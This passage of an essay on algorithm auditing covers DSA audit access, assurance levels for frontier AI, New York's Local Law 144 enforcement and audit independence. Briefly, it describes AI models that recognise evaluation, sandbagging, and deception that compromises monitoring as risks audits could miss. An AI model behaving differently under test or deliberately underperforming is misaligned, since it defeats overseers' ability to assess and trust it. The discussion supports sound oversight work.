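The EU's Digital Services Act makes very large online platforms pay for yearly audits. Koshiyama and colleagues place it at Level 1 because auditors assess the platforms' processes for reducing risk. But the law entitles auditors to see much more than those processes. Article 37(2) requires platforms to give them "access to all relevant data and premises" and to answer their questions (Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an online copy of the law's text).

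The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). Article 5 extends the auditor's access to personal data, IT systems, testing environments and staff, wherever the audit needs them. Platforms must also explain how their algorithms work and interact, and help auditors to carry out tests. Article 10(5) then sets a minimum for the work itself. Auditors must:

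- analyse and test the internal controls that the platform uses to keep itself compliant;
- analyse whether the platform meets each obligation, including by examining its algorithmic systems;
- run tests, including on algorithmic systems, wherever they have reasonable doubts or consider tests necessary.

Koshiyama and colleagues say they are describing the access that companies must grant, and a platform that refused a necessary test would be breaking the rules. In the preamble, the European Commission also says that audits of algorithmic systems should include tests, for example in simulated environments or on the live system. The Commission published the rules in February 2024, three months before the article appeared, so Koshiyama and colleagues may have written their account without them. An auditor who had no doubts and saw no need for tests might still never query an algorithm, and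 that audit would look much like Level 1. Auditors have not always used their powers fully. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) found a lack of technical depth in reports from the first round of audits.

No single level on the scale matches what a DSA auditor may see. The scale does not include interviews with engineers or office visits, and access to data and test environments could correspond to several levels, depending on what the audit needs.

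### Later proposals on access

Both laws fit the scale badly because access has more than one dimension. Casper and colleagues separate knowledge of a model's inner workings from "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and results of the company's own tests. An auditor can have either kind without the other. Casper and colleagues also use "grey-box" to mean partial access to the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities behind its answers, whereas Koshiyama and colleagues use it to mean having the true outcomes. An auditor who reports only "grey-box" access could therefore mislead readers.

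Casper and colleagues also explain why it helps auditors to see the inner workings of large neural networks. Auditors can find failures by querying a model, but no finite number of queries can prove that there are none. With white-box access, they can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, which helps them find damaging inputs much more efficiently. They can also train the model further on a few examples to see whether harmful abilities that developers suppressed return.

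Auditors can also examine what information the model represents internally. Suppose they want to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' political views. Auditors with black-box access can only try many conversations and look for signs of pandering, but those with white-box access can check whether they can work out the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If they can't, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt to the user's politics than a lack of signs in conversations. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect and still developing.

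The most capable general-purpose AI systems are often called *frontier AI*, and the companies that build them are harder to audit than a single hiring tool. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the whole company. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Typical access | What the audit could still miss |
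|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training data; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; interviews across departments | Sophisticated fraud; undisclosed training of other models |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; any process or decision; all relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment |
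| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Even the lowest of these levels includes interviews. Koshiyama and colleagues mention interviews only as a question for future work, and suggest that they may be necessary for the deepest audits.

Brundage and colleagues want this wider access because an accurate finding about one system can be misleading about the company. A developer may have several versions of a model, and the auditor may see only the best-behaved one. Its settings may also change after the audit. With the hiring tool, for example, an employer could change every selection rate by raising the cut-off score, without touching the model. Security practices also matter because a company can protect its public product well but store the model itself carelessly. A thief who copied the model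 could then run it without any of the safeguards the auditor had tested.

These proposals also link deep access to external rather than internal auditing. At AAL-3, auditors have white-box access to every model, and Brundage and colleagues say that someone other than the auditee must pay the auditors.

Such audits would be expensive and are mostly untried. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable straight away and called AAL-4 infeasible. Some of them work at organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in wider access for auditors.

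Tests at any level are informative only if a system behaves under test as it does in use. Volkswagen's cars did not, because their software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while a test was running. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, but the Volkswagen case contradicts its description of such audits' results as "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. Some AI models also show signs of recognising that they are being evaluated, which could affect how they respond. At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors use the model's inner workings to look for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests) and check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed.

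## From audit findings to assurance, and what happened in practice

Koshiyama and colleagues describe a process that starts with fixing the problems an auditor finds, continues through standards and monitoring, and ends with certification and, eventually, insurance. Parts of this process now exist in New York City and the EU, so the plan can be compared with what happened.

### Repair and re-audit

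Koshiyama and colleagues suggest five steps for an auditor with white-box access. The auditor interviews the development and business teams about their goals, examines the system with the developers, and writes a report with recommendations. The developers then make the changes, and another audit checks whether the system meets its targets. At the lowest access level, the developers assess themselves and receive recommendations and a list of later checkpoints, but the suggested process does not include a second audit.

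The second audit matters because a repair can create a new problem. In the earlier example, the hiring tool picked 45 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B. One repair the paper lists, reject option classification, changes decisions near the cut-off to favour the group that is doing worse. Suppose it adds eight applicants from group B, three of whom are suitable.

| | Before repair | After repair |
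|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Average odds difference | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| True positive rate, group A and group B | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.80 and 0.68 |
| False positive rate, group A and group B | 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.18 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 163 | 161 |

The impact ratio now passes the four-fifths rule, and the average odds difference is close to zero. But unsuitable applicants in group B are nearly twice as likely to be picked as those in group A, and suitable applicants in group B are still at a disadvantage. An auditor who rechecked only the impact ratio would miss both disparities.

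The repair might also be illegal. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes in employment tests. Koshiyama and colleagues warn that an audit can show that a system conforms to a chosen standard or code without establishing that it complies with laws the auditor left out of the criteria.

### Standards, red teams and traffic lights

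Assurance needs a standard to measure the system against. Koshiyama and colleagues expect general standards from bodies such as the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, and sector standards from bodies such as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. Not all of their examples suit this purpose. ISO/IEC 22989, for instance, mainly supplies shared definitions, which help auditors understand each other but aren't requirements that a system can meet or fail.

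They also suggest that designers write a statement of intention in advance, setting out what the algorithm is supposed to do. This would take little effort to write and would help auditors. If an employer had declared that its hiring tool should predict job performance, an auditor could object that the developers had trained it to copy recruiters' decisions instead.

The framework combines technical audits with impact assessments. Technical audits take place during development and continue as live monitoring, while impact assessments come before launch and can cover effects on human rights, society and the environment. Both deal with known risks. For unknown risks, Koshiyama and colleagues recommend red teaming, in which people act as hostile agents and try to expose a system's weaknesses.

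Red teaming suits some of the paper's unknown risks better than others. A red team could discover a new way to trick the hiring tool, but it would be much less likely to notice that recruiters were slowly losing the ability to judge a CV, because that can happen without an attack. To find that out, an employer would have to watch how recruiters work over months or years.

For monitoring, the paper favours a display with green, amber and red lights. The colours have two sets of meanings. After launch, they show how well a system is doing the job it was deployed for. In an audit, green means compliant and high-performing, amber means compliant but low-performing, and red means non-compliant. A company would need to state which scale it was using and what results trigger each colour, which the paper does not specify. A single light for fairness would also hide the conflicting results from different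 fairness measures in the repaired hiring tool.

### The objection to classing risk by sector

Koshiyama and colleagues object to treating whole sectors, such as healthcare or transport, as high-risk. They argue that a simple chatbot for booking medical appointments could become too expensive to build because it counts as healthcare. They also fear that strict rules would discourage medical systems that are risky but could save lives. They doubt that anyone can assess unintended consequences by classifying systems by use instead, though that approach seems less crude.

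The first objection is sound against a rule based on sector alone, but the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, which they cite, proposed requiring both a high-risk sector and a high-risk use. It gave hospital appointment scheduling as an example of a system that would normally not be high-risk. The EU's AI Act later listed particular uses, including recruitment. The second objection still applies to such lists, since a use that looks harmless when legislators write the list may later prove harmful. That is a reason to monitor systems after launch and revise the list, but the list is still useful.

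### New York's law in practice

Local Law 144 is a test of a much smaller version of the plan. Employers must publish a bias audit, but they do not have to fix any problems it finds, because the law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although the figure might help someone sue under other laws.

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University checked 391 employers for evidence of compliance. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), they spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and job-site profiles. In the final count, 18 employers had audit reports, 13 had the notices that the law requires for applicants, and 11 had both.

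These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, or may have used one without giving its output enough weight for the law to apply. Others may have sent their notices by email. The study's term for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing report breaks the law, is "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

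The published results were also surprisingly good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, produce ratios below that threshold. Several audit providers also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Although the interviews don't measure the market, they fit employers' incentives. Publishing a bad ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence, while publishing nothing risks a fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day, and only if someone notices.

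Holistic AI, the company that Koshiyama and Kazim founded, carried out one of the audits in the sample, that of the property company Lendlease. *Null Compliance* found that this audit gave no impact ratios by race or ethnicity, which is one of the main comparisons the law requires.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's financial watchdog, then examined how well the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's enforcement agency, DCWP, had reviewed 32 companies with published audits (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). DCWP found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

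The 17 are potential problems, and one company may account for several of them. They concern the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the review could not show how many others should have published one. Even among companies that had made an effort to comply, DCWP seems to have missed most of the potential problems found in a closer review.

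The complaints system worked badly too. DLA Piper reports that three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 helpline went to the wrong place. Timko and Schmidt add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. We therefore can't infer much about the number of violations from the small number of complaints.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It would not set up a process to find violations that no one had complained about, and it declined to investigate all of the Comptroller's potential cases. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement, so a lack of legal power does not explain these refusals. *Null Compliance* had taken a different view,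 describing the law as giving DCWP no proactive powers of investigation.

Those refusals came before Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner around the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* also orders a study of how algorithmic tools, including hiring tools, affect employees. The city is therefore better prepared to enforce Local Law 144, but in August Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement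 as depending on whether DCWP carried out the recommendations.

### The DSA audits and Wikipedia

Publication was far more complete under the EU's Digital Services Act. Nineteen providers of very large platforms and search engines published first-round audit reports at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The European Commission designates by name the platforms that must be audited, so a missing report is easy to spot.

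The auditors reach a conclusion on each duty and give an overall opinion on the platform. KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that also does DSA audits, found that 72% of opinions in the first round were positive, 17% were positive with comments and 11% were negative. However, the large accounting firms gave no opinion on how the platforms' algorithmic systems work, and they skipped duties that the Commission was investigating. Their caution is understandable, since the Commission might later contradict them, but they left out some of the duties that most needed checking.

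Holistic AI audited Wikipedia for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs it. In Holistic AI's *Auditing Wikipedia Under the Digital Services Act*, a Wikimedia lawyer explains that the audit covered matters such as complaint handling, transparency reporting, and risk assessment and mitigation. The auditors also spoke to some of the volunteers who write and moderate the encyclopedia, which was sensible because volunteers make many of the decisions that paid staff or algorithms make on other platforms.

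*Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"* (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024) describes the findings in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. The auditors found that the Foundation had not provided its terms of use in every official EU language, a non-material failure that affected eight countries, including Italy and Poland. They asked the Foundation to take control of the translations, because volunteers might accidentally change the meaning. They also recommended separate terms of use for the EU. The Foundation seems to have politely refused, answering that it would make its existing terms less focused on the US.

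KPMG found that Wikimedia's was the only first-round report without a negative conclusion on any duty. This could be because the auditor was generous or because the platform is low-risk. The Commission's behaviour slightly favours the second explanation. In November 2024, Dimi and Michele of Wikimedia Europe wrote that the Commission had asked every platform in the first group except Wikipedia for further information.

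The reported findings are about documents, translations and contact details, and none involves a measure of robustness, fairness, explainability or privacy. Holistic AI's best-known audit therefore provides little evidence about whether its founders' technical framework works.

In the second round, KPMG counted 79% positive opinions, 15% positive with comments and 6% negative. Yet it also lists 19 platforms with negative overall opinions. Only Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, received a fully positive overall opinion, while Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Wikipedia was not among the exceptions this time.

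The two sets of figures are compatible if the percentages count conclusions on individual duties, because a single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative. Suppose a platform has 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all of them is 0.94⁵⁰, or about 5%. The overall opinion therefore barely distinguishes a platform with one small failure from one with many serious ones.

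The improvement is also hard to interpret. Deloitte, another firm that audits platforms, notes in *Spotlight on the year 1 DSA audit outcomes* that platforms interpreted terms differently, which led to significant variations in some benchmarks. If platforms help define what counts as compliance, a higher pass rate may reflect better conduct, easier benchmarks or both.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

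Under both laws, the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who is too critical may lose the client. FTI Consulting, for example, was more critical of X in the first DSA round than the accounting firms were of their clients, and X then changed auditor. Other auditors could easily conclude that X was punishing criticism, though the change does not prove it.

Critics use the term "audit-washing" for audits that make a company look responsible without holding it to account. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu of the German Marshall Fund, a policy research organisation, warned in 2022 that poorly defined audits could give false assurance. The AI Now Institute argued in 2023 that relying on audits could further strengthen technology companies. Birhane and colleagues found that only some AI audits lead to accountability.

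The framework adds to the risk. Koshiyama and colleagues assume that the auditor will recommend repairs, and then call for another audit of the repaired system. A firm that does both is judging its own advice. The commercial interest of Holistic AI's founders is also a reason to check their forecasts against other evidence.

The DSA contains some serious protections for auditor independence. Under Article 37(3), an auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. The fee cannot depend on the result, and the same firm cannot audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules limit the temptation to be lenient in order to win consulting work, but auditors can still be tempted to be lenient to keep the audit itself.

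Publishing audits is another partial answer. Because the New York audits were public, the Comptroller's staff could find problems that DCWP had missed. But publication also gives employers a reason to withhold bad results when they can plausibly argue that the law doesn't apply to them.

The best reply from within the framework is that assurance requires standards fixed in advance. An auditor has less room to please a client when someone else has set the test and the pass mark. The DSA audits show how important this condition is, because the law set the duties but left some of the benchmarks open.

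Another solution is to take the choice of auditor away from the auditee. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. They assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their pollution readings checked. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Software audits are harder to check than pollution readings, but they could use the same payment system.

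### The forecasts of law, certification and insurance

Laws in New York City and the EU fit the forecast that laws would increasingly require audits, but some newer American laws do not. Connecticut's law on hiring tools, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on Local Law 144 but requires notices instead of bias audits, as the Washington Legal Foundation explains. Courts there may still consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers have a reason to commission audits voluntarily. Illinois also requires notices rather than audits, and it bans AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment.

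Koshiyama and colleagues listed several possible forms of certification, including certificates for systems, engineers and "responsible AI" officers. They left open who the certifiers would be and how they would differ from auditors. In December 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission partly answered these questions by publishing ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Outside bodies can certify companies against it, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers.

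The prediction that organisations would be certified has come true, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not whether a particular algorithm is fair or safe. A company could have good procedures for finding and recording bias and still sell a hiring tool with an impact ratio of 0.67.

"Towards Algorithm Auditing" predicted that insurance for algorithms would become a significant market, with prices based on an understanding of each risk vertical. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Other insurers have moved towards limiting their cover for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Companies whose ordinary policies contain those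 exclusions may need to buy separate AI cover, and insurers would have a reason to ask for an audit when pricing it.
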